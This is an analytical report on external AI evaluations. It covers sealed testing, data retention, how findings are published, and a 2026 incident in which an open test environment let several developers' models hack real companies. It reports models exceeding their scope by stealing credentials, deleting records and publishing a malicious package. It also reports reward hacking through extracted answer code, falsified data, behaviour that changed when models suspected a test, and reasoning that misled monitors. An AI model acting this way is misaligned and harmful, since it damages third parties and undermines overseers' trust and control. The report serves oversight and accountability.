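### What privacy technology can and can't do

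Tlaie and Farrell treat this as a problem of making sure the right people get the required information and no one gets anything else. Suppose an evaluator has 200 secret questions about laboratory work, a developer has a secret model, and both want to know only how many questions the model answers correctly.

The evaluator and the developer first need to protect their inputs, the test questions and the model. They can load both into an enclave, where neither side can read what the other has put in, or use homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with encrypted data without decrypting it. To verify the model, the enclave computes a hash of the model file, a short string that will almost certainly change if anybody alters the file. The developer has already given the evaluator the hash of the version it plans to release. If the two hashes match, the developer hasn't swapped the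 model.

The model gets 143 answers right. To protect the output, the enclave releases only the total, perhaps with a little random noise, so that it reports 142 or 145. Adding noise in this way, known as differential privacy, makes it harder to infer individual answers or training examples from published results. To verify the output, the enclave could attach a zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that the reported result follows from the agreed calculation without revealing the questions or the model. Finally, the two sides need rules, which Tlaie and Farrell call flow governance, on who may start the test, who may release the result and who keeps the log.

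Much of this was not ready for frontier models when Tlaie and Farrell wrote in March 2025. They considered homomorphic encryption far from usable with modern language models. They thought enclaves were the most promising way to protect inputs, but did not know whether enclaves could handle models with billions of parameters. No one had shown that zero-knowledge proofs would work at that scale either. Bucknall and colleagues add that the proposals they reviewed for auditing with such proofs protect the model but let the developer see the whole audit, including the questions. They knew of no work that could prove to an evaluator that a developer's API wasn't logging the evaluator's questions.

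Sealed testing has some limits that better engineering won't remove. A matching hash verifies only the model file, not the filters and standing instructions around it. Noise that protects individual answers can also push a result across a safety threshold. A log that nobody can edit still preserves false entries, so it would not have exposed the commands that agents faked in the Hugging Face case. If neither side can see inside the environment, neither may notice when the model starts doing something it shouldn't. Sealed testing therefore suits a fixed list of questions much better than an agent with tools and a network connection.

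### How long the data last

Developers' published retention terms for ordinary customers are only a rough guide to what happens in evaluations. In *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), OpenAI promises eligible API customers that it won't keep their prompts or the model's responses after processing a request. Other customers' content may stay in abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days by default, according to Arkolith's *OpenAI Keeps Zero Data Retention for Frontier Models*, a secondary account of OpenAI's documentation. Customers need approval for zero retention, and it doesn't cover every feature.

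Anthropic now keeps data from customers who previously had zero retention for 30 days. It then deletes the data automatically, unless its safety systems have flagged them or the law requires it to keep them. Anthropic also promises to record all access to the data in a log that reviewers can't change. The exception for flagged data could affect evaluators more than most customers, because evaluators' questions about viruses and cyberattacks are the kind that safety systems are designed to flag.

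Bucknall and colleagues could not establish whether developers used zero data retention in outside evaluations, or whether an evaluator could verify that a developer had kept no data. The contracts that would specify how long each side keeps test data are generally not public.

Hurel and colleagues want storage rules to cover how long evaluators keep transcripts, and contracts to require evaluators to destroy data. They also suggest environments from which nobody can export anything. These are sensible measures against model theft, but early deletion is a poor rule when something has gone wrong. The activity that METR examined ended on 13 July 2026, and METR received the larger set of transcripts on its third visit, which began on 15 August. Under a strict 30-day limit, the last of those transcripts would have been deleted on 12 August.

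The EU's Code of Practice sets much longer retention periods. Developers that sign it must keep reports of serious incidents for at least five years and detailed records of their safety and risk management for at least ten, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. But these duties fall on developers, not evaluators, and an evaluator's raw transcripts may not count as such records. Evaluation contracts could address this by suspending deletion as soon as either side suspects an incident, and by requiring both sides to keep the run record after the more sensitive material is deleted.

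## Who receives the findings, and who decides what is published?

The evaluator and the developer keep most of the raw data from a test, so everyone else depends on the findings, which are the conclusions the evaluator draws from the data. A finding is useful only if it reaches someone who can act on it, and the developer often has a say in who receives it.

### From the evaluator to the release decision

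The evaluator normally reports first to the developer's safety team. According to the Frontier Model Forum, internal teams assess risk by measuring what the model can do and then examining the safeguards, and outside results can inform both stages.

One of the better documented cases is OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family of models. According to the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), four private red-teaming firms had access from 3 June 2026 and worked for more than a month. They looked mainly for universal jailbreaks, which are attacks that defeat the safeguards on many requests. OpenAI changed the safeguards as findings came in and states that it dealt with every finding before launch.

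OpenAI also wrote an internal Safeguards Report, which its Safety Advisory Group used to make a recommendation. The company then decided that the safeguards were good enough for general release. The public card summarizes the internal report without details that might help attackers. Since the summary covers the red-teaming firms and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the advisory group presumably saw some account of their findings. The group may have read the evaluators' own words or only a summary by OpenAI's staff. OpenAI doesn't name the four firms, so outsiders can't ask them whether they agree that OpenAI fixed everything.

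Evaluators also can't always check whether a fix works. OpenAI said that it had fixed a problem in the safeguards of GPT-5.5, an earlier model, and that external red-teaming had confirmed that the launch version blocked every verified serious cyber jailbreak. UK AISI could not run the tests it needed to check the final version. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) concluded that the public had only OpenAI's word to rely on. This is slightly too strong, because people outside OpenAI had tested the safeguards, but the public had only OpenAI's account of their findings.

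### Boards, governments and affected outsiders

Evaluators' findings are mostly just assumed to reach a developer's board. In its account of the GPT-5.6 decision, OpenAI mentions the advisory group and "the company", which may or may not include the directors. Brundage and colleagues want boards to receive full audit reports, but this is still only a proposal.

Governments learn of some findings directly because their own institutes run the tests. A private evaluator's findings are more likely to reach a regulator through the developer. For instance, the EU's Code of Practice calls for developers' reports on their models to cover external evaluations, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu. There is little public evidence that private evaluators send unpublished findings directly to governments.

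Evaluators sometimes notify outside parties affected by their findings. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes previously unknown flaws that OpenAI's Astra model found during testing in widely used software, including a database system, a browser component and a mobile device. Irregular says it is disclosing all of them to the relevant parties. SecurityBrief UK reported that after a test in which a model acted outside its intended scope, UK AISI worked with GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, to notify the affected users.

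Both examples concern computer security, where researchers customarily report flaws privately to whoever can fix them. This custom may not carry over well to other fields. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* mentions that a version of Sol identified a way to evade certain systems that screen orders for synthetic DNA, though a malicious person would find it inconvenient to use. The companies that run these systems have an obvious interest in the details, but it is less clear whether the evaluator, the developer or a government should tell them.

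### How findings reach the public

A system card puts many results in one place, next to the developer's explanation of why it released the model. The developer chooses how much detail to include, and often includes little. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared several developers' reports with STREAM, a checklist of what readers need to interpret a biology or chemistry test. It also found that developers reported on the same test in different ways. In OpenAI's report on its o3 model, one test of laboratory protocols met 11 of the 20 applicable criteria at least in part, and a set of long questions on biological risk met 8 of 22. No test in the report on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro met more than 5 of 19. The best result for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 was 11 of 23. Counting criteria is a crude measure of quality, and newer cards may do better, but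 readers of these reports would often have struggled to tell what a score meant.

The developer also decides where in the card a finding appears. For OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), UK AISI placed the model in simulated cybersecurity tests where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs (12%), Astra attacked open-source software suppliers that were not part of the task. When the instructions ruled out internet use more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500. OpenAI reports these figures in the body of the card, along with UK AISI's warning that Astra may have behaved differently because it suspected a simulation. The safety overview at the front doesn't mention them. There, OpenAI cites its own tests as evidence that Astra is better than Sol at staying within its authorised scope.

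On 28 September, 25 days after the card came out, UK AISI published its own post on the finding, reporting that Astra carried out such attacks in simulations more often than previous OpenAI models had. UK AISI's results in the card don't include that comparison. The institute's finding and OpenAI's can both be true, because a model can improve on most tests of scope and get worse on one. But somebody who read only the overview would have formed a more favourable impression of the model than somebody who read the institute's post.

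An evaluator's own report can describe the methods and limits at length, even if the developer has reviewed it first. It can also correct for changes in the test. According to the GPT-5.6 card, Sol solved 19 of 197 challenges in FrontierCyber, Irregular's test of attacks on real software and hardware. Irregular's later report on Astra uses the same snapshot of the test for both models, and gives scores of 34 out of 226 for Sol and 86 for Astra. Comparing Sol's old score with Astra's new one would suggest that the success rate rose from 10% to 38%, but on the same snapshot it rose from 15% to 38%.

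Some evaluators can publish without the developer's approval. METR noted in its report on OpenAI's GPT-5 that OpenAI had to approve the text, and that this was not true of any other METR report on its site. Approval is easiest to avoid when the evaluator needs nothing from the developer. In a LessWrong post that sorts assessments by the secrets they depend on, Buck of Redwood Research lists the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation's evaluation of DeepSeek as relying on no private facts from either side. DeepSeek lets anyone download its models, so the centre didn't have to ask for access, as an evaluator of an unreleased model would.

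### The same finding in two documents

METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol shows what can change between an evaluator's report and a developer's summary. METR wanted to estimate the model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes on tasks that the model completes half the time. But Sol often cheated, for example by extracting hidden code that contained the expected answer, so the estimate depended heavily on how METR counted those attempts. METR (2026) published its account on 26 June, and OpenAI's card is dated 9 July.

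| | METR's report | OpenAI's summary in the card |
|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure; 71 hours if METR discards those attempts; over 270 hours if cheating counts as success | No figures |
| Reliability | None of the figures is a robust measurement | The time-horizon result is not a robust measurement |
| Rate of cheating | Higher than for any public model METR had tested with the same agent software | "Unusually high" |
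| Possible causes | The model's own tendencies, the prompts and the wording of the tasks | Better instruction following, and training that makes the model more persistent |
| Main conclusion | Sol would not enable fully automated AI research, and does not reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement | Sol would not enable fully automated AI research |
| Future models | If they misbehave less visibly, they may have learned to evade detection | Not mentioned |
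| OpenAI's control over the text | OpenAI had to approve the report | Not mentioned |

OpenAI labels its paragraph as its own summary, links to the full report and gets the main conclusion right. It had a decent reason to leave out the figures, since METR didn't trust them and "270 hours" would have made a misleading headline. But readers who see only "not robust" can't tell that the test had largely stopped working as a measure of this model. The highest estimate is more than 20 times the lowest, and even the middle one has a 95% confidence interval of 13 to 11,400 hours.

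METR therefore based its conclusion on other evidence, including test scores that OpenAI had shared with it and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. OpenAI's summary does mention that METR considered results and incident reports from the company. OpenAI marks the explanation about persistence as its own with "We believe", but puts it in the middle of a paragraph about METR's findings, where a hurried reader could easily attribute it to METR.

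The card's most serious omission is that the outside organisation needed OpenAI's approval to publish. Readers of the card see the organisation agreeing with OpenAI that the model is below a dangerous threshold, but they would have to follow the link to learn about the approval requirement.

OpenAI's summaries sometimes keep inconvenient caveats. In the Astra card, OpenAI reports that Apollo Research had three days for its tests, and could use the model heavily, with its reasoning visible, for only two of them. Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of one simulated research task, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol, but its reasoning often showed that it knew it was being tested. OpenAI includes Apollo's view that, because of this and the short testing time, the low rates are not substantial evidence about whether the model is aligned.

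### Publication terms

Evaluators and developers negotiate publication terms in contracts that the public rarely sees, but some evaluators describe theirs. The terms cover what the evaluator must keep confidential, whether the developer may read a draft, what either side may remove, how long publication can take, and whether the developer can stop it.

METR worked on Sol under a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve the report. METR defends part of this arrangement, arguing that a developer will share more technical detail if it knows the detail won't spread, and that it is reasonable for the developer to check a draft for trade secrets. METR and OpenAI informally agreed that OpenAI would look only for such material and not judge METR's conclusions about risk. METR says the review did not change its conclusions or tone.

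The contract gave OpenAI more power than the informal understanding suggests. METR could freely publish anything that depended only on public information, but OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on private information, which the public had no other way to reach. METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

A veto can affect a report even if the developer never uses it. An evaluator who needs approval may write a milder first draft and could still truthfully say that review changed nothing. There is no sign that METR did this, but readers of a report written under such terms have no good way to check.

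SecureBio describes narrower rights for the developer. It shows developers its reports in advance so that they can identify confidential business information, which SecureBio removes from the public version. Developers may not remove results for being unfavourable. SecureBio also withholds biological information that could help somebody cause harm, and decides what counts by using a set list or by consulting academics, civil society groups and governments. If it redacts anything, it states whether the redactions materially affect the conclusions. Stating this takes little effort and is very useful, because readers who can't see the missing material still learn whether it matters.

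These are SecureBio's stated principles, not contract terms. They are hard to reconcile with OpenAI's 2025 statement that it approves evaluators' publications, unless OpenAI limits its approval to accuracy and confidential material. METR's case shows that an evaluator and a developer can share an understanding that approval is limited in this way without writing it into their contract.

Apollo does not appear to have published its terms for ordinary pre-release tests. Any terms for work inside OpenAI would be a poor guide to Apollo's three-day test of Astra. The Astra card includes one of Apollo's caveats, but doesn't show whether Apollo could have published it if OpenAI had objected. In its Astra report, Irregular thanks OpenAI for its commitment to testing and explains that it left out technical details because the flaws may still be present in systems in use. Irregular doesn't state whether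 OpenAI reviewed the report or paid for the work.

A developer that must approve a report can delay it by replying slowly, which gets less attention than a veto. Neither METR nor SecureBio mentions a deadline for the developer's comments. A finding published two months after a release may still help researchers, but it comes too late for the release decision or the first customers. SecureBio tries to publish its report alongside the company's so that nobody takes its findings out of context. METR's review of part of Anthropic's February risk report took longer to appear. METR lists its publication date as 8 May 2026, though the work itself may account for most of the gap.

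Contracts could solve much of this by giving the developer a fixed number of days to list confidential facts, then letting the evaluator publish everything else. Evaluators may struggle to get such terms on their own. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "can almost dictate terms" to evaluators. Conrad Stosz, who chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, called transparency in the field "quite poor overall right now".

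### What government institutes share

UK AISI gives developers detailed results before release, and much of the public record of its work appears in the developers' system cards. For Astra, it reported on how well the model could reason without writing its reasoning down and how well it could control what it did write. It also found that up to 80% of the summaries of Astra's reasoning were missing in some long simulated cyber runs. Developers can use such a finding immediately, and it also affected the institute, which intended to use those summaries to monitor models during its own cyber tests.

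UK AISI also publishes separately, as it did with its September post on Astra. After the summer test in which models went beyond their intended scope, both UK AISI and OpenAI published accounts, and OpenAI identified the other developer only as "another lab". UK AISI keeps some of its material private too. Buck groups its tests of dangerous capabilities with METR's as work in which the evaluator withholds facts behind its conclusions. Keeping a test set private would be one sensible reason to do this.

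Less is public about how the US centre handles results from its pre-release agreements. It published its evaluation of DeepSeek, but that was a foreign company's downloadable model, so the decision is weak evidence of what the centre would publish about an unreleased American one.

Both institutes belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which has ten members, including the European Union, Japan and Kenya. It was called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes until it shifted its focus to the science of evaluation. The network's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) sets out shared guidance for third-party evaluators. According to UK AISI, members showed one another evaluation tools at a meeting in Seoul and discussed the difficulties of testing AI agents.

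Institutes can share all of this without revealing anything about a particular unreleased model. It is unclear whether they also exchange confidential findings, or how findings are shared within a government. UK AISI, for example, presumably tells the relevant departments when it finds a serious risk, but the public can't see which departments it tells or how soon.

### Verdicts based on private facts

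An assessor who has seen confidential material can publish a conclusion, such as that things look fine, without stating the private facts it relies on. Buck calls this "evidence-laundering", though he doesn't mean it as a criticism and expects to change the term because it sounds so negative. The term doesn't cover reporting a specific private fact, even though readers must trust that the fact is true.

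Readers can assess a report's conclusions better when it states the facts behind them. Suppose an assessor reports that a company's monitoring system caught 90 of 100 planted attacks. A reader who can't verify the number can still ask whether 90 is enough, or whether the attacks were realistic. If the assessor reports only that the monitoring is adequate, the reader has to trust the assessor's judgement on these questions as well as its honesty.

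METR's report names the kinds of evidence behind its conclusion about Sol and explains why METR's own measurement failed, but it doesn't give the scores that OpenAI shared. Readers can therefore follow the argument but can't check one of its main premises.

Brundage and colleagues argue for confidential review because many facts about safety and security are legitimately secret, and outsiders would need expert help to interpret them anyway. Companies already give financial auditors access to their accounts and security testers access to their networks, and these reviewers report conclusions without publishing everything they saw. Assessors limited to public facts would have to ignore much of the best evidence.

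The argument for publishing some details and withholding others is strongest in security. METR says one of its staff members spent three weeks trying to get past some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. Publishing every detail could have helped others exploit them, but keeping the whole exercise secret would have left the public unaware of the weaknesses.

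Finance is an imperfect precedent because auditors can depend financially on the companies they audit. One reader of Buck's post brought up Arthur Andersen, the audit firm that, in the reader's account, kept quiet about fraud at Enron because Enron was too valuable a client to lose. An AI evaluator that needs a developer's goodwill to get access to the next model faces a similar temptation. Buck agreed that this was concerning, and added that Redwood depends less than some others on official relationships with developers. Brundage and colleagues would require independence safeguards and a standard report covering scope, level of assurance, reasoning and conclusions. They would let the company correct factual errors but not influence the verdict.

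Confidential review is defensible on those terms, but publishing only a verdict is not. An assessor can nearly always state what kinds of evidence it saw, what it asked for and didn't get, who could have blocked publication, and what would have changed its conclusion. None of this reveals trade secrets. Without this information, the public can't tell a careful review of strong evidence from an uncritical review of whatever the company chose to provide.

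A developer may also refuse access altogether, and the assessor then has to decide how to score it. Buck sees problems with both giving a best guess and giving a low score for secrecy. A best guess lets a developer with unusually bad practices score better by hiding them. A low score for secrecy no longer describes the actual risk, and the developer's staff may dismiss it because they know more than the assessor. AI Lab Watch, a project that rated AI companies on safety, initially gave Google a poor security score because the company had disclosed little. Some people at Google DeepMind then found the ratings less credible.

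A better approach is to report security and disclosure separately. Suppose the public evidence about a company's security is consistent with any score from 3 to 8 out of 10. The assessor should publish that range, with a separate mark for disclosure. A customer or regulator that requires at least a 6 should then treat the requirement as unmet, because the company hasn't shown that it meets it. This gives a company with good security a reason to prove it, without accusing any company of having poor security. As more companies provide this proof, it becomes more reasonable to suspect that those that still refuse have poor security.

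Ranking companies may make them less willing to share private information. Buck notes that METR deliberately made it very hard to compare companies in its *Frontier Risk Report*, which avoids attributing some information to particular developers. Giving up these comparisons is sensible if the aim is to learn about the overall level of risk, but it does little to help a customer choose between two companies.

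## What happened when one contractor's test environment was open to the internet?

Irregular's environment for hacking tests had an internet connection that, by the company's own account, nobody had intended. Models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google used it to break into real organisations' systems. Evaluators and developers have a routine for passing on scores, but in the summer of 2026 Irregular and its clients discovered that they had much less of one for tests that harm third parties.

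The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model receives a fictional scenario and must break into another machine to find a hidden piece of information, the flag. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the instructions described the environment as a simulation without internet access. OpenAI reports that its models had similar instructions. Both companies' models ran with reduced safeguards, as is usual in capability testing. A model that came across a real company's website therefore had some reason to treat it as part of the exercise, and fewer safeguards to keep it from attacking the site.

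Nobody disputes that the environment was open, or that the people responsible failed to notice in time. Anthropic says neither it nor Irregular knew about the connection until late July. It accepts that both companies fell short on several measures that could have helped: checking every route to the internet before the tests, monitoring the logs while they ran, and reading more of the transcripts or network logs afterwards. People agree much less on how many incidents there were and whose mistake caused them.

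### Anthropic's review

OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach on 21 July 2026. The breach was unrelated to Irregular, but the news prompted Anthropic to search its own past cyber tests for signs that Claude had reached the internet from environments that should have been closed. Anthropic began the search on Thursday 23 July, found suspicious transcripts that day and stopped all its cyber evaluations. By Friday it had identified three incidents.

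The search covered 141,006 evaluation runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access. In six of them, Claude had broken into a real organisation:

- In four runs of one test, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target. It obtained credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data.
- In one run of another test, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry of Python software. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and Claude used credentials from it to get further into that company's infrastructure.
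- In one run of a third test, an internal research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application.

Anthropic therefore counted three affected organisations. The count includes only organisations whose infrastructure Claude broke into, so it leaves out any other owners of the 15 systems.

On Monday 27 July, Anthropic notified Irregular and contacted the three organisations. It initially reached two of them, and neither had noticed anything. The earliest of the three incidents dated from April, so an affected company could have gone about three months without knowing that someone else's test had compromised it. PyPI's security systems had automatically removed the malicious package, but the removal didn't lead Anthropic or Irregular to discover the open connection.

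Anthropic could reasonably have called Irregular sooner. It had stopped its own tests on Thursday, but Irregular had other clients, and only Irregular could close the environment for all of them. There is no sign that any model reached a real system during those four days, but a short warning on Thursday evening would have taken very little effort.

Anthropic's first search, which used AI agents to find the relevant transcripts, also missed a set from other tests with internet access. Staff found these transcripts in August while collecting material for METR, which has since agreed to investigate. They contained a fourth incident, from January 2026, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task. Anthropic announced this on 9 September, as The Straits Times reported in *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early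 version of Claude*. The known total at Anthropic is now four incidents and seven runs, all in tests built by the same contractor.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and tests unrelated to hacking. It first scanned them for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, which flagged 9.2 million transcripts (about 2%) for Claude to review. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

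This is fairly good evidence that Anthropic's records contain no other incident on this scale. But finding four known cases is a small test of a search method, and Claude may not be a reliable judge of other Claude models' transcripts. When Anthropic ran some of its new automated monitors on the old incidents, the monitors missed the PyPI attack because Mythos 5's written reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated. A reviewer could make the same mistake about an undiscovered incident.

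### The first explanation changes

In July, Anthropic reported that Opus 4.7 had extracted credentials and gained access to a company's data. In September, after a second examination, Anthropic added that the model had also downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.

Anthropic also partly withdrew its explanation. In July it had described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a model failure, because Claude had believed that everything it encountered was part of the simulation. By September it thought it should not have made such strong claims based on Claude's stated beliefs. Its researchers had restarted the models from various points in the transcripts and changed the evidence they saw. Mythos 5 kept attacking when the researchers made it clearer that the internet was real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target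 was a real company and assumed that it was allowed to attack. It attacked much less often when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

The internal research model had seemed the most encouraging case because it stopped on its own once it worked out that its target was real. When the researchers restarted it, it usually continued attacking. Anthropic now says the original outcome may have been lucky.

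The other developers' accounts deserve similar caution. OpenAI says its model mistook a real website for part of the exercise, and Axios reported that Google's model stopped as soon as it realised it had reached real companies. Both accounts may be accurate, but a single run is weak evidence of what a model would usually do.

The test environment was still at fault, and Anthropic still believes that the incidents would not have happened if the environments had been closed as intended. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) argues that one misconfigured environment is a problem of managing a supplier, not evidence of what models can do, as it would be if four developers had lost control of four models. This explains how the models got out, but it doesn't fully explain the damage, because most runs never left the simulation and the models that did leave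 behaved quite differently from one another.

### How the other developers found out

Irregular contacted OpenAI on 29 July, two days after Anthropic had contacted Irregular. OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face had prompted Anthropic's search, which in turn led to OpenAI learning of its own incident. The dates suggest that the other three developers would have learned much later, or perhaps never, if Anthropic had not searched.

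OpenAI published its account on 4 August, relying largely on Irregular's investigation. A model had broken into one real website, then found and used credentials to operate it. Irregular had identified no impact beyond the site's own data, but its audit was still under way. OpenAI did not say when the incident happened. It said Irregular had told it of related incidents at other developers, but it did not name those developers.

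Meta's case came out through the press. On 5 August, The Information reported that Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 had breached an unidentified company and changed its internal systems, according to a Reuters story in The Korea Times, *Meta's AI model hacked another company during testing, The Information reports* (2026). Meta confirmed the incident the same day. A spokesperson blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular" in a statement quoted in Willison's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026). Meta also said that Irregular had alerted it and that it would publish a full retrospective, according to Hindustan Times' *Meta's AI model ‘hacked’ another company's systems during testing*. It is unclear whether Meta would have announced the incident then if the press had not reported it.

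Blaming the contractor did not satisfy the American senator Blunt Rochester (2026), who wrote on 7 August to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, about the company's containment, its detection of unusual activity and how it authorises tests with reduced safeguards. She was right to raise these issues with Meta, because although Irregular may have left the connection open, Meta was responsible for the model and for the contractor it chose. Anthropic more sensibly said it would approach the fixes as if it alone were responsible.

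Google was the last developer to disclose what had happened. On 18 September, after The Wall Street Journal reported the incidents, it confirmed that its Gemini model had broken into three companies' systems in May. *Google's AI hacked three companies in testing* (Sabin, 2026) quotes an Irregular spokesperson as saying that the relevant developers had heard about the problem in late July. Heather Adkins, Google's vice president of security engineering, said that her team had contacted the affected companies and worked with Irregular on changes to its testing. None of the remarks Sabin quotes explains why Google waited.

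The table sets out the order of events. Anthropic has two rows because it found its incidents in two stages.

| Developer | When it happened | Who found it | Who told whom | When the public learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, first three incidents | From April 2026 | Anthropic, 23–24 July | Anthropic told Irregular and contacted the three organisations on 27 July | 30 July, from Anthropic |
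| Anthropic, fourth incident | January 2026 | Anthropic, in August | Anthropic told the affected parties, on a date it doesn't give | 9 September, from Anthropic |
| OpenAI | OpenAI gives no date | Irregular | Irregular told OpenAI on 29 July | 4 August, from OpenAI |
| Meta | Early July 2026 | Irregular | Irregular told Meta, by its own account in late July | 5 August, from The Information; Meta confirmed it that day |
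| Google | May 2026 | Apparently Irregular | Irregular told Google, by its own account in late July; Google told the affected companies | 18 September, from The Wall Street Journal; Google confirmed it that day |

OpenAI made a public statement six days after Irregular's warning, while Google took about seven weeks. A developer can have a good reason to wait, such as giving the affected companies time to repair their systems, but Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed their incidents without naming the victims, and Google could probably have done the same. Because Google had said nothing, the public record showed only three affected developers for most of August and September, when Irregular knew of at least four.

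### One scenario or several?

Irregular published its own account, *Addressing Recent Incidents*, on 14 August. It concentrates on one test, in which a model helps a malicious employee of a medium-sized company get sensitive data. Irregular's engineers invented a name for the company. They normally check that such names don't belong to anybody, but this time they missed a real domain with that name. The instructions gave the model both the company's name and the internal addresses of the simulated target. In the vast majority of runs the model stayed inside the simulation, but in "a handful" it targeted the real domain.

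This account fits Anthropic's incident with Opus 4.7. It also fits OpenAI's case, since OpenAI says its fictional target's name matched a real domain. Sabin describes a matching name in Google's case too. Irregular adds that one model strayed to a site with a somewhat similar name and found publicly posted credentials.

Irregular also says that the issue "originated from a single evaluation scenario" and that the developers' disclosures are "not materially separate incidents". This is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's statement that each of its first three incidents involved a different fictional scenario. In the PyPI case, the model found a made-up company's setup instructions, which mentioned a package that didn't exist. A mistake in choosing a company's name does not explain that attack or why another model scanned thousands of targets.

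On the most charitable reading, Irregular meant only the disclosures that came after Anthropic's, which may all have involved the scenario with the matching name. Irregular's summary begins with those later disclosures, and Irregular says in the body of its account that it will mainly discuss one incident. But a reader would naturally take "the issue" to mean the whole affair. Anthropic's version deserves more weight on this point because it describes each incident separately, and because Anthropic has released the transcript of the PyPI attack, so others can check at least that case.

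The incidents have the open internet connection in common. The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* quotes Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, who said that a shared root cause is not the same as a single incident. He is right, and the difference affects how much needs checking. Irregular could solve the problem by retiring one scenario if only that scenario was at fault, but if the environment was at fault, every test that ran in it needs checking, including those where all the names were safely fictional.

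Woodward also objected to Irregular's explanation of how it missed the real domain. Irregular cites a human oversight, says the domain was not widely known, and warns that someone can register a matching domain after engineers design a test. Woodward argued that only one of these can be the real cause. This is slightly unfair, because a careless check and an obscure domain could both have contributed. But looking up whether a domain exists takes very little time, so its obscurity is a weak excuse. If the domain already existed when Irregular designed the test, the main failure was the first check, and repeating the same check before each run would not have fixed it.

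The two companies also describe the instructions differently. Irregular emphasises that the instructions included the target's location and did not direct the models to approach the real domain. Anthropic emphasises that none of the prompts in its four incidents specified which systems were in scope or limited where Claude could search. Both accounts can be true, because giving a model a target's address does not forbid it from attacking other systems. Limiting the attack to the given addresses might have prevented some of the break-ins, though Opus 4.7's behaviour suggests that the limit would have had to be quite explicit.

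### Irregular's critics and its replies

A week before Irregular published its account, The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reported that the company had declined to say whether Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta were the only clients affected (Martin, 2026, *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*). A spokesperson said that the investigation was continuing and that Irregular could not "go into further details". The spokesperson described the three developers' cases as "the exact same evaluation-environment issue" and said that there were "no current open issues".

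Martin asked whether "issues" meant faults in the configuration or undisclosed incidents. Irregular declined to clarify, and didn't respond when he asked whether its investigation was looking for further incidents. Neither Irregular nor the three developers answered questions about whether the affected organisations were considering legal action or whether law enforcement had been in touch.

Google's later confirmation makes these replies look worse. Irregular says that it told the relevant developers in late July, so it already knew about a fourth client on 7 August. In its 14 August account, Irregular said it had waited for public comments from "all relevant customers", but Google did not comment publicly until five weeks later. Further down, Irregular referred more accurately to allowing "some of the relevant parties" to complete their disclosures. Irregular may well have had a duty to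 keep Google's name confidential, which could justify declining to comment but not telling readers that every relevant customer had already spoken.

The Record criticised the account for adding nothing to earlier disclosures and for not giving the total number of incidents. Woodward pointed out that it gave no dates, did not name anyone responsible for the fixes and offered no way to tell whether the fixes had worked. The Record compared the account unfavourably with the UK AI Security Institute's report on a separate incident, which gave the number of events and the times the institute detected them.

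Irregular says it ensured that affected third parties were notified of the incidents, so one of The Record's criticisms, that Irregular did not say whether they had heard, is mistaken. A fairer criticism is that Irregular does not say who notified the third parties, when, or how many there were.

Irregular's strongest defence is that hacking tests are hard to monitor. They produce enormous logs full of attacks, and ordinary security software flags nearly all of them. Irregular says that incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually late in the run after hundreds of steps. Justin Elze of TrustedSec, a security consultancy, replied that such monitoring is essentially the job Irregular is supposed to do.

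Elze has the stronger argument, at least if the environment was supposed to be closed. Any traffic to a public address would then have been a warning sign, whatever the model was doing, so an analyst would not have needed to separate permitted attacks from forbidden ones. Anthropic's second search started from much the same signs. A model's reasoning also can't change the result of a network traffic check, though it did change the results of some of Anthropic's monitors.

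Irregular's defence is stronger if it expected some traffic to leave the environment. The company argues that controlled internet access is sometimes essential, because real attackers use the internet and a closed test may underestimate what they could do. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports, citing a person familiar with the matter, that Irregular had cut off internet access entirely for the models it tests until it has a new process for containing them. This was a sensible response to the incidents, but by Irregular's own reasoning it probably makes some of its results less informative in the meantime.

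### What remains unknown

The total number of affected runs is still not public. Anthropic has counted seven. Google has confirmed three companies, but Sabin's report gives no number of runs. Irregular gave a rate of fewer than 1 in 10,000 but hasn't said how many simulations it ran, so readers can't calculate a total from it.

The rate may also understate the problem. Anthropic's first search found six affected runs among 141,006, or about 1 in 23,500, but many of the 141,006 may have had no open connection. Neither company has published a more useful figure, which is how often a model attacked a real system when it was in one of the affected tests and the connection was open.

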